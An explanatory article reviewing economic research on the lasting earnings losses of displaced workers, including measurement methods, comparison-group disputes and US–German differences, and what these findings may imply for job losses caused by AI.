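# What Research on Displaced Workers Predicts About the Lasting Costs of AI-Driven Job Loss

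## What is a displaced worker, and what counts as a scar?

Job displacement is the permanent loss of a job because the employer closed, cut staff or abolished the position, not because of the worker's conduct. Economists have studied it closely since the early 1990s, when they began to follow individual workers through many years of government earnings records. They found that people who lose steady jobs this way often earn less than similar people who kept theirs, and that the gap can last for decades. Scarring is the usual term for damage from a job loss, or from a long spell without work, that remains after the person is working again. Examples include lower pay in a new job ten years later and lasting damage to health. Pay that a worker misses while unemployed is a cost of job loss but not a scar.

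Most of this research is about recessions and shrinking firms, and much of it predates today's artificial intelligence (AI). It matters for AI because it is the fullest record of what happens to people after their jobs disappear.

### Which job losses count

The official American definition, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), covers wage and salary workers aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. It excludes workers who quit for a better job or are fired for misconduct or poor work. It also excludes workers on temporary layoff, because their employer plans to call them back. The self-employed are left out too, so a freelance illustrator whose clients switch to image generators would not count as displaced.

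The count also excludes people who were never hired. If a firm responds to new software by leaving vacancies unfilled, employment falls but no one is displaced. This hurts applicants, who have no lost job to report.

Ordinary layoff statistics cover more than displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* for its survey of employers groups permanent job cuts with firings for cause, the end of seasonal jobs and suspensions from pay of more than seven days. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, put American layoffs at about 9 million a quarter at 2011 employment levels, while the Bureau counts 7.4 million displaced workers over the three years from 2023 to 2025.

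Davis and von Wachter write that many of those layoffs, perhaps most, cause little financial loss or hardship. Research on displacement deliberately concentrates on the serious cases. Their main sample consists of men aged 50 or under who had held their jobs for at least three years, at firms with 50 or more employees, and who left during a mass layoff. Only about a third of male workers of that age in the industries studied would meet the job tenure and firm size requirements alone. Multiplying an average loss from this research by a headline layoff figure therefore gives a total that is far too high.

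The three-year condition defines a long-tenured worker, someone who had held the lost job for some years. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan 1992), the Pennsylvania study that set the pattern for most later ones, required six years. Long-tenured workers have something to lose because their pay may reflect skills that only one firm values, an unusually good fit with the job, or a union contract, none of which transfers easily to a new employer. Limiting the sample to these workers also makes quits rarer in it. A related study of the Pittsburgh area implied that only about 2 percent of workers with four or more years in a job quit in a year.

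### Why economists study closures and mass layoffs

Suppose a researcher finds that people who lost their jobs earn less five years later than people who kept theirs. The job loss may have caused the gap, or employers may have let go workers whose pay would have stagnated anyway because of poor performance or failing health.

A plant closing removes most of this ambiguity. Virtually everyone loses their job when a plant closes, as Hu and Taber point out, so the loss carries no information about the individual. In *Layoffs and Lemons*, Gibbons and Katz theorize that when a firm can choose whom to lay off, other employers infer that the workers it chose have low ability and offer them less. The theory predicts lower pay and longer unemployment after a selective layoff than after a closing. For white-collar workers, they found that pay fell substantially more after layoffs than after closings.

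Closings are too rare to support every kind of study, so most researchers use mass layoffs, which are large and lasting cuts in one employer's workforce, usually of at least 30 percent. Davis and von Wachter require that a firm with at least 50 employees shrink by 30 to 99 percent over two years. The firm must not have grown sharply just before, and its employment the year after must still be below 90 percent of the starting level. The 99 percent ceiling excludes some genuine closures, but they impose it because a firm that vanishes from the records may only have lost its link to an earlier identification number.

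In *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin (2017) estimated how many of the workers who leave a shrinking firm leave because it is shrinking. They matched employer records to a household survey that asks people why they left a job. At firms that shrank by 30 percent or more, only 55 percent of leavers gave a reason such as layoff, slack work or bankruptcy. The others had taken another job, retired or left for other reasons. But a worker who sees the cuts coming and finds a new job first will report a quit. To account for this, they compared how often workers gave each reason at shrinking firms and at stable ones, and attributed the excess to the shrinking. By this method, they estimated that the contraction caused about 85 percent of the departures, and their estimates of earnings losses were close to those from the employer records alone.

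Managers in a mass layoff still choose whom to keep, so the workers who lose their jobs may be weaker on average than those who stay. One test avoids this problem by comparing everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with everyone at firms that had no mass layoff. Davis and von Wachter report that this gives very similar losses, which is fairly strong evidence that the scars do not just reflect weaker workers being laid off.

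The mass-layoff method misses many displaced workers. In data from Flaaen and colleagues, only 28 percent of the departures that workers attributed to their firm's distress took place in a mass layoff. In the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics count, 44 percent of long-tenured displaced workers lost their jobs because their employer abolished a position or shift, more than lost them because their workplace closed or moved. This gap matters for AI because an employer that uses software to do one department's work while the rest of the firm grows would never cross a 30 percent threshold. The employer might also be choosing which individuals to keep, in which case the inference that Gibbons and Katz described would apply again.

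### Earnings records and the Displaced Worker Survey

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of data. The first is administrative. Employers report each worker's pay to state unemployment insurance systems or to the Social Security Administration, and researchers link those reports across years and employers. Jacobson and colleagues had 13 years of quarterly earnings for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers, together with the size, industry and location of their firms. With such data, researchers can see earnings fall before a layoff and track them for years afterwards, without relying on anyone's memory.

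The records lack almost all other information. Pennsylvania's included a worker's sex, year of birth and tenure, but not the reason for leaving a job. People who moved to another state, retired or became self-employed disappeared from the data, and about 20 percent of long-tenured workers who left their employers never had recorded earnings in Pennsylvania again. Jacobson and colleagues therefore kept only people with some earnings in every calendar year. This avoids counting retirement as a loss of earnings caused by displacement, but it also excludes people who looked for work and found none. When Flaaen and colleagues used survey answers to add back the zero earnings of people still looking for a job, the estimated lasting losses roughly doubled.

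The second source is the Displaced Worker Survey, which the US government has added to its monthly survey of about 60,000 households every two years since 1984. Interviewers ask whether anyone in the household lost or left a job in the past three calendar years for one of the reasons in the official definition. They then ask about the old job's pay, industry and occupation, whether the person got advance notice, and how long they went without work. The survey provides workers' occupations and the reasons they lost their jobs, which earnings records usually lack, and it includes people who have stopped working.

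The survey interviews each person only once and relies on their memory. Farber (2015), in *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath*, notes that people may be more likely to remember a job loss that went badly, which would make older losses look worse than they were. He also doubts that quits and layoffs can be clearly separated. A firm that wants fewer staff can freeze pay and wait for people to leave, and the survey will not count those people as displaced. The survey also has no comparison group. Farber treats the survey and the records as complementary, with the survey better suited to studying re-employment and weekly pay in the first few years and the records to studying long-run losses.

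### How to measure a scar

A scar is a difference between what happened and what would have happened. Jacobson and colleagues define the loss in a given year as

loss = expected earnings if displaced − expected earnings if never displaced,

where both expectations start from what was known several years before the layoff, since pay often starts to fall while the firm is declining. Nobody observes the second term. Researchers estimate it from a comparison group, similar workers who were not displaced.

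Suppose a worker earned $50,000 before a layoff and, some years later, earns $50,000 again, adjusted for inflation. If similar workers who kept their jobs now earn $60,000, the scar is $10,000 a year, even though a before-and-after comparison would show no loss.

The estimated loss depends on the comparison group. Most studies of earnings records compare displaced workers with workers who stayed with their employer for some years after the layoff date. Davis and von Wachter find that adding ordinary leavers, including those who quit, to the comparison group cuts the estimated loss by about a quarter, because these workers also tend to lose some earnings. They think the true loss is closer to the larger estimate.

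An annual loss of $10,000 can come about in quite different ways. The worker may have fewer hours, or the same hours at a lower hourly rate, or may have spent part of the year out of work. Most earnings records show only the total. Washington State is unusual in making employers report hours as well, and Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, used its records to split the two for people displaced around the 2008 recession. In the first year nearly all of the loss came from missing hours. After five years about 70 percent of it came from lower hourly pay. (They reserve the word "scarring" for a pay penalty that the job loss itself brings, for example through the bad signal it sends to employers. The wider meaning applies here.)

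The Washington figures largely exclude people who leave the labour force, meaning those who neither work nor look for work. Among long-tenured workers displaced from 2023 to 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were outside the labour force in January 2026, compared with 49 percent of those aged 65 and over. Some of the older group would have retired anyway and others left earlier than they wanted to, but the figures don't show how many did each.

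To compare a short, deep loss with a long, shallow one, economists convert each into a present value, a single sum today in which later years count for less. Davis and von Wachter add up 20 years of losses and discount them at 5 percent a year:

present value = L₁ + L₂/1.05 + L₃/1.05² + … + L₂₀/1.05¹⁹

where L₁ is the loss in the year of displacement. If the worker above loses $10,000 every year for 20 years, the plain total is $200,000. The last year's loss counts for only about $3,960 today, and the present value is about $131,000. That equals 2.6 years of the old $50,000 salary. It also equals about 17 percent of what the worker would have earned over the same period at $60,000 a year. Both scales appear in the literature and they describe the same loss, so a figure in "years of earnings" needs a second look before anyone sets it beside a percentage.

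### Exposed jobs, attributed layoffs and replaced jobs

None of the data described so far identifies job losses caused by AI. The Displaced Worker Survey does not list automation as a reason for losing a job, so a worker whose job was automated would probably report an abolished position or insufficient work. Public discussion relies instead on two other kinds of figure, neither of which is a count of displaced workers.

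AI exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for. An analysis from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, uses "exposure" only for what AI could do and "usage" for what people in the occupation already do with it. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on usage. Some measures use human judgements and others use ratings by language models, and the resulting rankings do not fully agree. Exposure scores also include tasks that AI would help a person do better, so an occupation with a high score could shrink, stay the same size or grow.

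An AI-attributed layoff is one that the employer says was caused by AI. The people may really have lost their jobs, but the evidence for the cause is the employer's word. Brookings gives a good reason to distrust it, which is that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Announced job cuts are a less direct measure of displacement, because an employer can carry them out partly by not replacing people who leave. The monthly tally in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), for example, counts announced cuts.

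To show that AI replaced a job, researchers must establish that the employer stopped paying a person for the work, that AI now does it, and that the job would probably have survived otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to establish because occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many other ways, such as how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily the work can be done from home.

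If someone loses ten years of seniority and a well-fitting job, some of the damage could be the same whether the cause was a recession, import competition or a language model, but other parts could differ a great deal. The best-known estimates come from long-tenured workers at firms in steep decline, some of them in regions where unemployment was already in double digits. AI could remove single positions at prosperous firms, and Brookings observes that much of the exposed clerical work is spread across the country, so other jobs may be within reach. AI could also remove the same kind of job everywhere at once, which would leave displaced workers with fewer places to use their old skills. The question is which findings about past job losses depend on what the worker lost, and so carry over to AI, and which depend on the circumstances of the loss.

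## How large are the earnings losses, and how long do they last?

Five or six years after a mass layoff, long-tenured workers typically earn 15 to 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Estimates that cover everyone who loses a job are smaller. Economists agree more about the first few years than about later ones, because the estimated loss after ten years depends heavily on whom they compare the displaced workers with.

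### The Pennsylvania study

The 25 percent figure comes from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), which studied workers in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. Everyone in the sample had been with the same employer for at least six years at the start of 1980. The sample was limited to people born between 1930 and 1959 so that early retirement would not distort the results. The 6,435 displaced workers left their employers between 1980 and 1986. Their firms had at least 50 employees in 1979 and had since shrunk by 30 percent or more from their peak in the late 1970s. The comparison workers met the same age and tenure conditions but stayed with one employer through the end of 1986.

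About three-quarters of the displaced workers were men, and about three-quarters worked in manufacturing. The median displaced worker was 37 in 1979 and earned $23,593 that year, about 5 percent less than the median comparison worker. All the Pennsylvania amounts are in 1987 dollars. The researchers estimated that workers with this much seniority made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally.

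The workers' earnings began to fall below expected levels about three years before they left their jobs. By their last quarter in the old job, they were earning about $1,000 a quarter less than expected, and temporary layoffs accounted for about half of this early loss. In the first year after they left, the average loss was about 40 percent of their 1979 earnings. Earnings recovered somewhat over the next few quarters, but the gap barely narrowed after the third year. In the fifth year, the workers were still earning about $1,600 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to roughly 25 percent of their 1979 earnings.

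Jacobson and colleagues estimated the present value of the loss at about $50,000 per worker, counting from three years before the job ended to six years after. They thought the loss would probably continue at about $6,000 a year until age 65, which would bring the total to about $80,000, or more than three years of the average displaced worker's old earnings. Only about $20,000 of the $80,000 came in the period up to six quarters after the layoff, so unemployment in that period could explain at most a quarter of the total. Most of the loss came later, when people were working again for lower pay.

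The losses were widespread, but they varied more by place than by age or sex. Workers born in the 1930s and 1940s lost almost the same percentage of their earnings in the fifth year, and those born in the 1950s lost slightly more. Men lost more dollars than women, but women lost a larger share of their earnings (32 percent against 26). The researchers estimated a fifth-year loss of 34 percent for someone who lost a job in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the local economy was very weak, and 19 percent for someone who lost one in Philadelphia in 1985, when jobs were plentiful. The Philadelphia figure suggests that much of the loss would have occurred even without a collapsing regional economy.

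### Measuring the loss against forgone growth

A worker's old pay is a poor baseline for measuring the loss, for two reasons. In an invented example that illustrates both, Ana loses her job and Ben, who works at another firm, keeps his. Their yearly earnings, adjusted for inflation, are as follows.

| | Five years before the layoff | Year before the layoff | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $40,000 | $38,000 | $37,000 |
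| Ben | $44,000 | $46,000 | $50,000 |

Ana now earns $3,000 less than she did at the start. Ben's pay has risen by $6,000, and if hers had too, she would be earning $46,000. Her loss is therefore $9,000, which is the $3,000 fall plus the $6,000 of growth she missed. The $4,000 gap between them at the start is not part of the loss, because it existed before she lost her job.

The other problem is that pay can dip before the layoff. Suppose a researcher's records begin in the final year before the layoff. Ana's pay has fallen by only $1,000 since then and Ben's has grown by $4,000, so the estimated loss is $5,000. This estimate leaves out the rest of the loss because Ana's pay was already low when the records began. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that their own estimate would have been nearly 50 percent smaller if they had used only one year of earnings from before the layoff.

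The real workers who left in the last quarter of 1981 look much like Ana. In 1986 they earned $2,108 less than their average for 1974 to 1979, while the comparison workers earned $3,095 more than theirs. The loss was the sum, $5,203. Comparing only the leavers' own earnings before and after would leave out the $3,095, which is more than half of the loss.

To combine workers who lost their jobs at different times, Jacobson and colleagues estimated a single equation. Economists now call this kind of analysis an event study, and most later research on displacement uses some version of it:

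yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + xᵢₜβ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the earnings of worker i in quarter t.
- αᵢ is the worker effect. It covers everything permanent about a person that raises or lowers pay in every quarter, such as ability, even if no one has recorded it.
- γₜ is the time effect. It covers whatever moves everyone's earnings in a given quarter, such as a recession.
- xᵢₜβ adjusts for age, separately for men and women, since pay usually rises with age and then levels off.
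- Dᵏᵢₜ is an indicator that equals 1 if, in quarter t, worker i is k quarters past the job loss, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k stand for quarters before it. For comparison workers, every indicator is always 0.
- δₖ is the effect of displacement k quarters after the job loss, which is the number the researchers want. A loss makes it negative.
- εᵢₜ is the error term, meaning everything else that affects pay that quarter.

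Σₖ means the sum over all quarters k, from 20 before the job loss to 26 after it. For each worker, at most one indicator equals 1 in any quarter. The indicator for k = 12 equals 1 in early 1985 for someone who lost a job in early 1982, and in early 1984 for someone who lost one in early 1981. The equation thus treats these two workers as being in the same position three years after their job losses. If Ana and Ben were the only workers and age made no difference, the worker effects would account for the $4,000 gap between them, the time effects would account for Ben's $6,000 of growth, and δ five years after the layoff would be −$9,000.

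These estimates assume that without the layoffs, the earnings gap between the two groups would have stayed the same. Nobody can test this assumption directly, and it would be wrong if firms tended to lay off people whose pay was growing slowly anyway. Jacobson and colleagues checked for this by letting each worker's earnings follow a separate trend. The estimated losses were slightly larger, so slow growth before the layoff does not seem to explain them.

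They also looked at long-tenured workers who left firms that had not made large cuts. Their earnings dropped only half as much and recovered within three to five years. But many of these workers probably quit for something better, and those who did may account for most of the quick recovery. If AI removes single positions at healthy firms, the workers who lose them may not recover as quickly.

### Connecticut and the Displaced Worker Survey

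Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, repeated the analysis with state records from Connecticut. Displaced workers' earnings there fell by more than 30 percent at first and were still as much as 15 percent lower six years later. In Washington State after the 2008 recession, Lachowska and colleagues found a 16 percent loss after five years. Lasting losses have appeared in different places and decades, but Pennsylvania looks like a severe case.

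Couch and Placzek attribute the difference between Pennsylvania and Connecticut to the share of displaced workers who claimed unemployment benefits. In both states the losses fell mainly on claimants, and Pennsylvania had an unusually high share of them. Connecticut's claimants still had earnings losses of 32 percent after five years, according to a comparison compiled by Lachowska and colleagues.

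Jacobson and colleagues compared Pennsylvania workers' weekly pay in their old jobs with their weekly pay soon after they returned to work. The median worker who claimed no unemployment benefits earned 1.5 percent less, while the median worker who claimed for 26 weeks or more earned 41 percent less. The benefits need not have caused the larger losses. People who walk straight into another job have little reason to claim, and people who quit usually cannot. A sample of claimants therefore includes fewer people who quit, but it overrepresents those who struggled most to find new jobs.

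An average loss of 25 percent may describe rather few workers. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate loss for each displaced worker and found that most recovered quickly, while a small number with catastrophic losses raised the average loss. Workers' recorded characteristics explained only a small part of the variation, so it would be hard to identify the worst-hit people in advance.

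Estimates from the Displaced Worker Survey are even smaller. Farber studied people who had lost a full-time job, regardless of tenure, and had another full-time job when they were surveyed, up to three years later. Like Jacobson and colleagues, he counted both the fall in these workers' pay and the pay growth they missed.

| Years in which the jobs were lost | Fall in own weekly pay | Growth missed | Total loss |
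|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–91 | 11.3% | 1.8% | 13.1% |
| 1997–99 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| 2007–09 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| 2011–13 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

In the late 1990s, displaced workers who found full-time jobs earned almost as much as before. Nearly all of their loss was the wage growth they missed, because other workers' wages were rising quickly.

The survey figures are lower than those from earnings records mainly because they measure something narrower. Farber's weekly pay for full-time workers is close to a wage rate, while the records cover everything a person earned in a quarter or a year, so they also reflect weeks without work and moves to part-time jobs. These were a large part of the losses in the 2007–09 recession. Only about half of the people who lost jobs in those years had one in January 2010, and of the re-employed people who had lost full-time jobs, a fifth were working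 part-time. The low survey figure for 2011–13 also misses losses from time without work, since only 68 percent of those job losers had held any job since, a lower share than in any survey period before the recession.

The samples differ too. Many people in the survey had held their jobs only briefly and had little to lose. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Farber found that new pay as a share of old pay was about 29 percent lower for people who had held the lost job for more than 20 years than for those who had held it for less than one. The survey also measures losses against pay in the lost job, which may already have fallen before the job ended. Farber's comparison group is a cross-section of full-time workers, many of whom had changed jobs, while the Pennsylvania study used people who had stayed in their jobs for years.

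Farber's figures are probably the better guide for a typical worker who loses a job and soon finds similar hours elsewhere. The figures from earnings records are better for a worker who had many years in the job, and they come closer to the total cost.

### The dispute over comparison groups

Most researchers working with old records compare laid-off workers with people who kept their jobs for the next six or ten years, a group that can be identified only in hindsight. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, argues that this exaggerates the lasting earnings loss, because it compares people who face the usual risks of working life with people selected for having escaped them.

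He shows the problem with a simulation in which job loss has no lasting effect on earnings. Workers earn 10 in each period they work and have a 15 percent chance of losing their job in any period. Those who lose a job earn nothing for that period, then find a new one at the same pay. After a first job loss, workers earn 8.5 per period on average because they still face the 15 percent risk, while workers who never lose a job earn 10. A researcher who compares the two groups would wrongly conclude that one job loss permanently cuts earnings by 1.5 per period.

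Krolikowski then applied both methods to data from 1968 to 2009 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same American households repeatedly. The usual method compares people after their first job loss with people who had not lost a job. His alternative compares people who lost a job in a given year with people who did not lose one that year, whatever happened to either group before or afterwards. Both methods gave an initial earnings loss of around 30 percent. After ten years, the usual method still gave a loss of about 25 percent, while the alternative gave less than 5 percent, and from the eighth year its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the methods was statistically significant for several years in the middle of the decade after job loss, but not in the last two, so the exact size of the ten-year gap is uncertain.

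Krolikowski's alternative method can understate the losses. In the first couple of years after losing a job, people in the survey had a chance of more than 10 percent a year of losing another, compared with an average of 4.5 percent. If the first job loss caused the later ones, for example because new hires are the first to be let go, the earnings lost from them should count as part of its effect, but the alternative method leaves them out. To estimate how much this could matter, Krolikowski assumed that the first job loss caused all of the extra risk. The ten-year loss then came to about 9 percent, still far below 25 percent.

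Jacobson and colleagues deliberately defined the loss by comparing displacement with keeping the job indefinitely, and Krolikowski notes that they discussed the consequences in a 1993 book. Their method, which is the usual one, estimates how much a worker loses when a secure job ends. The other method estimates how a worker's earnings would change if they avoided one particular layoff and then faced the same risk of layoff as everyone else. In the Cleveland Fed's *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings* (2017), Krolikowski suggests that policymakers will often care more about the second estimate, and this seems right for AI. If AI keeps removing jobs for years, few people in exposed occupations can expect to keep one employer indefinitely. The usual method also attributes losses from later layoffs to the first one, so multiplying its estimate by the total number of layoffs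 counts some losses twice.

Still, 5 or 9 percent should not replace 25 percent as the estimate for long-tenured workers. Krolikowski's sample includes people with short tenure and people who were fired, who had less to lose than long-tenured workers. His correction should also be smaller where few workers later lose their jobs. Farber found that only about 3.2 percent of workers with more than ten years in a job lost it over the three years from 2005 to 2007, so excluding future job losers would barely have changed a comparison group of such workers. In the Pennsylvania sample from the early 1980s, about 35 percent of workers lost their jobs, so the overstatement there could be substantial. Davis and von Wachter required their comparison workers to stay only three years, and they still found losses that lasted up to 20 years.

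Estimates also depend on whether researchers compare displaced workers with everyone or only with people in the same firm or industry. When Jacobson and colleagues used workers who kept their jobs at the same shrinking firms, the estimated loss fell by about 20 percent, because those workers' pay had suffered too. Comparing within an industry can change the estimate far more. Five years after losing their jobs, people from finance, insurance and real estate were earning only 3.5 percent less than expected when measured against all comparison workers, while people from steel and other primary metals were earning 40 percent less. Both groups lost about 25 percent when Jacobson and colleagues compared them with workers who stayed in the same industry. The estimates changed because pay was growing fast for those who stayed in finance and shrinking for those who stayed in metals.

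The choice of comparison group will complicate any study of job loss caused by AI. If AI lowers pay across a whole occupation, comparing laid-off workers with colleagues who kept their jobs will miss the loss that both groups share. Comparing them with workers in unrelated occupations will include that loss, but will also include the effects of anything else that made pay in those occupations diverge.

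The estimates are probably too low because the sample includes only workers with some earnings every year. If Jacobson and colleagues had included the workers who disappeared from Pennsylvania's records and counted their earnings as zero, the estimated loss would have been about 15 percentage points larger, or around 40 percent in the fifth year. That figure is too high because some of those workers were still earning money elsewhere, so the right correction is between zero and 15 points.

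## Why do earnings not recover once people are back at work?

Five years after losing their jobs, the displaced workers in Washington State were working only about 14 fewer hours a quarter than expected. Most of their 16 percent earnings loss came from lower hourly pay, which unemployment alone does not explain.

Suppose an insurance clerk earned $30 an hour in a job she held for ten years and now earns $24 at another company. Her old employer may have paid everyone well. Economists call the part of pay that comes from the employer rather than the worker's skills an employer wage premium. If losing this premium explains the drop in earnings, workers who move to an equally high-paying employer should lose nothing, and workers laid off by low-paying employers should lose little.

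Or the clerk may have been an unusually good match for her old job. In that case she would lose pay even at an equally generous employer, and the loss would last until she found another job that suited her just as well.

The clerk may also have had skills that are worth less elsewhere. Some skills are firm-specific, such as knowing the old company's claims system, and others are occupation-specific, meaning they pay more in one occupation than in others. If this explanation is right, people with long tenure should lose more, people who stay in their occupation should lose less, and the clerk's earnings should recover somewhat as she learns her new job.

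Finally, she may have lost the next job too. Newly hired people often do, and each time they have to start over. If this is the main problem, the earnings of people who avoid a second job loss should recover.

These explanations can all be true at once. Repeated job loss differs from the others because it can be why someone never regains a premium, a good match or a set of skills.

### Separating the worker from the employer

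An employer's pay premium is how much more it pays than another employer for the same worker. Researchers can't measure this by comparing average pay, because a firm with high average pay may just hire more skilled people. In 1999 the economists Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis published a method that solves this problem by following people who change employers.

Call the clerk's old company North and her new one South. The reasoning goes like this:

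1. Find people who moved between North and South in the ordinary course of their careers. Each of them is the same person before and after the move, so differences in ability cancel out. If people who go from South to North typically gain 10 percent, and people who go the other way lose 10 percent, North pays a premium of about 10 percent relative to South.
2. Connect the firms that exchange no workers through firms that do. If South in turn pays about 5 percent more than East, then North pays about 15 percent more than East, even if nobody has ever moved between them. Firms with no such connection drop out of the analysis.
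3. Subtract each employer's premium from its workers' pay. Whatever a person consistently earns after that, at any employer, is the worker effect.

In practice, researchers estimate everything at once from millions of records, with the equation

log payᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + θₜ + uᵢⱼₜ

where ψⱼ is the premium at employer j. As in the event-study equation, the other terms are a worker effect (αᵢ), a time effect (θₜ) and an error term (uᵢⱼₜ). When a worker changes employers, αᵢ stays the same, so the predicted change in pay is just the difference between the two premiums, apart from the general movement in θₜ.

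The method would go wrong if people changed employers mainly because they had found a job that suited them personally, since their gains would then reflect the match and not the employer. If premiums drive pay, workers who move to a higher-premium employer should gain as much as workers who make the opposite move lose. Lachowska and colleagues found that this was nearly true for ordinary job changers in Washington. They also left displaced workers out when estimating the premiums, so that the cost of displacement could not distort the estimates.

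Lachowska and colleagues then estimated match effects. They took each worker's average pay at each employer, adjusted for the year and time in the job, and subtracted the worker effect and the employer's premium to get the match effect. A clerk who earned 8 percent more at North than predicted from her worker effect and North's premium has a match effect of about 8 percent there.

The direct effect of displacement is the part of a worker's loss that premiums and matches don't explain. It includes lost seniority, lost firm-specific skills that grew with time in the job, and the bad signal that a layoff may send to other employers.

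The table applies this to the clerk and to the real workers in Washington. It uses log points, which add up across the parts of a change. One log point is close to 1 percent when changes are small. The clerk's fall from $30 to $24 is 22 log points.

| Source of the loss in hourly pay | Clerk (invented) | Washington, after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Employer premium | 10 | 2.0 |
| Match | 8 | 6.5 |
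| Direct effect | 4 | 3.0 |
| Total | 22 | 11.5 |

### Washington: mostly lost matches

The Washington sample consisted of 2,690 people who lost their jobs between 2008 and 2010 after at least six years with the same employer. Their hourly pay immediately fell by about 13 log points (roughly 12 percent) and had hardly recovered five years later.

The loss of employers' pay premiums explained 17 percent of the long-run fall in hourly pay and 9 percent of the fall in earnings. The loss of good matches between workers and employers explained 57 percent of the fall in hourly pay, and the direct effect of displacement explained the other 26 percent.

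Premiums mattered so little because only a minority of displaced workers moved to less generous employers. Lachowska and colleagues sorted employers into five groups by the size of their premiums, and 70 percent of the displaced workers found jobs in the same group or a higher one. Their pay still fell, and a worker who moved to an employer with exactly the same premium could expect to earn 17 log points less. The 30 percent who moved to a lower group lost 29 log points on average, and lower premiums accounted for almost two-thirds of that loss.

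The direct effect was large at first and then shrank, which fits the idea that people rebuild seniority and learn new jobs, but the match effect did not shrink. Lachowska and colleagues suggest that these workers had stayed with their employers for six years or more because they were unusually well matched, and that such good matches are hard to find again, especially after a recession.

The "match" effect, though, can include several kinds of loss. The equation has no term for occupation, so if the clerk had moved into a warehouse job that made no use of her knowledge of insurance, much of her loss would appear as a lost match. The match effect also includes pay that a company's internal rules had set above what the worker could earn elsewhere, which has nothing to do with how well she did the work. The Washington results are therefore good evidence that employer-wide premiums were not the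 main cause of the losses, but weaker evidence about what the main cause was.

The 2020 article by Lachowska and colleagues gives the same main results as the 2019 revision of their working paper: premiums account for 17 percent of the wage loss and matches for more than half. In their June 2018 draft, by contrast, premiums accounted for 25 percent of the wage loss, and the long-run earnings loss came almost evenly from hours (45 percent) and hourly pay (55 percent). The later version has a smaller sample and excludes people whose apparent job loss was really a merger or a change in the employer's identification number.

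### Germany: mostly lost premiums

*The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) reached almost the opposite conclusion for West Germany. It used three decades of social security records on men aged 24 to 50 who had worked for at least three years at an establishment with 50 or more employees. It compared each man who lost his job in a mass layoff or closure with a similar man who did not.

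Ten years later the displaced men were earning about 15 percent less, close to the American figures. Their daily wages fell by 8 to 9 percent at first, and the gap slowly narrowed to about 6 percent. The wage premiums their employers paid also fell by about 6 log points and recovered very little over 15 years, so in the long run the drop in premiums was about as large as the drop in wages.

The differences between employers also fit the premium explanation. Men who had worked for the least generous fifth of employers lost no premium on average, and their wages eventually recovered fully. Men from the most generous fifth lost more than 10 log points of premium, and their wages stayed down. Changes of industry, occupation and establishment size explained some of the wage loss, but together they explained less than premiums alone. Much of the loss that seemed to come from changing occupation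 arose because people who changed occupation ended up at lower-paying employers.

Jarosch (2021), in *Searching for Job Security and the Consequences of Job Loss*, tests the role of occupation-specific skills more directly, also with German data. People who returned to the same industry and occupation had somewhat smaller wage losses than others, but their losses were still substantial. Jarosch concludes that specific skills play a limited role in Germany. He notes, however, that Huckfeldt found substantially smaller losses among Americans who stayed in their occupation, so this conclusion may not hold in the United States.

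### Why the two countries differ

Schmieder and colleagues compared the two studies and calculated that premiums explain about 75 percent of the wage loss in Germany and about 15 percent in Washington. Some of the difference arises because workers in the two places moved between high- and low-paying employers in different proportions. If the German workers had moved in the same proportions as the Washington workers, premiums would have explained about 50 percent of their loss. With the German proportions, the Washington figure would rise to just over 30 percent.

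That closes between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap. The rest comes from differences between workers who made the same kind of move. Germans who moved to a more generous employer usually got a raise, as the premium explanation predicts. Workers in Washington who made that move gained much less or still took a pay cut. Those in Washington who had worked for low-paying employers also lost a lot of pay, even though they had little premium to lose.

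Nobody has established why premiums play a smaller role in Washington than in Germany. Lachowska and colleagues report that differences in sample selection and statistical method do not explain the gap. They speculate that formal occupational training in Germany makes workers' skills easier to use at another employer, so workers there would lose less when a particular job match ends. Schmieder and colleagues point to the depth of the 2008 recession and the weak job market after it. They also suggest that the Washington sample may include more low-paying workplaces, such as individual outlets of restaurant and retail chains, because its minimum size applied to the whole firm rather than to each establishment.

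A European comparison makes it less likely that the disagreement is purely technical. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to seven countries and found that premiums explained about 35 percent of the wage loss in Spain and almost all of it in Portugal. Lachowska and colleagues cite a study of Ohio by Moore and Scott-Clayton, which also found that premiums played only a minor role. Evidence from two states may not hold for the whole United States, but a forecast for American workers should probably not assume that their losses are mostly lost premiums. That assumption is a reasonable starting point in much of Europe.

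### Losing one job after another

Stevens (1997), in *Persistent Effects of Job Displacement*, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics to estimate how much of the lasting loss comes from later layoffs. The working-paper version, *Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement*, reports that earnings were 25 percent lower and wages 12 percent lower in the year after a job loss. Six or more years later, both were still about 9 percent lower. But among people who had not lost another job, earnings were only 1 percent lower and wages 4 percent lower.

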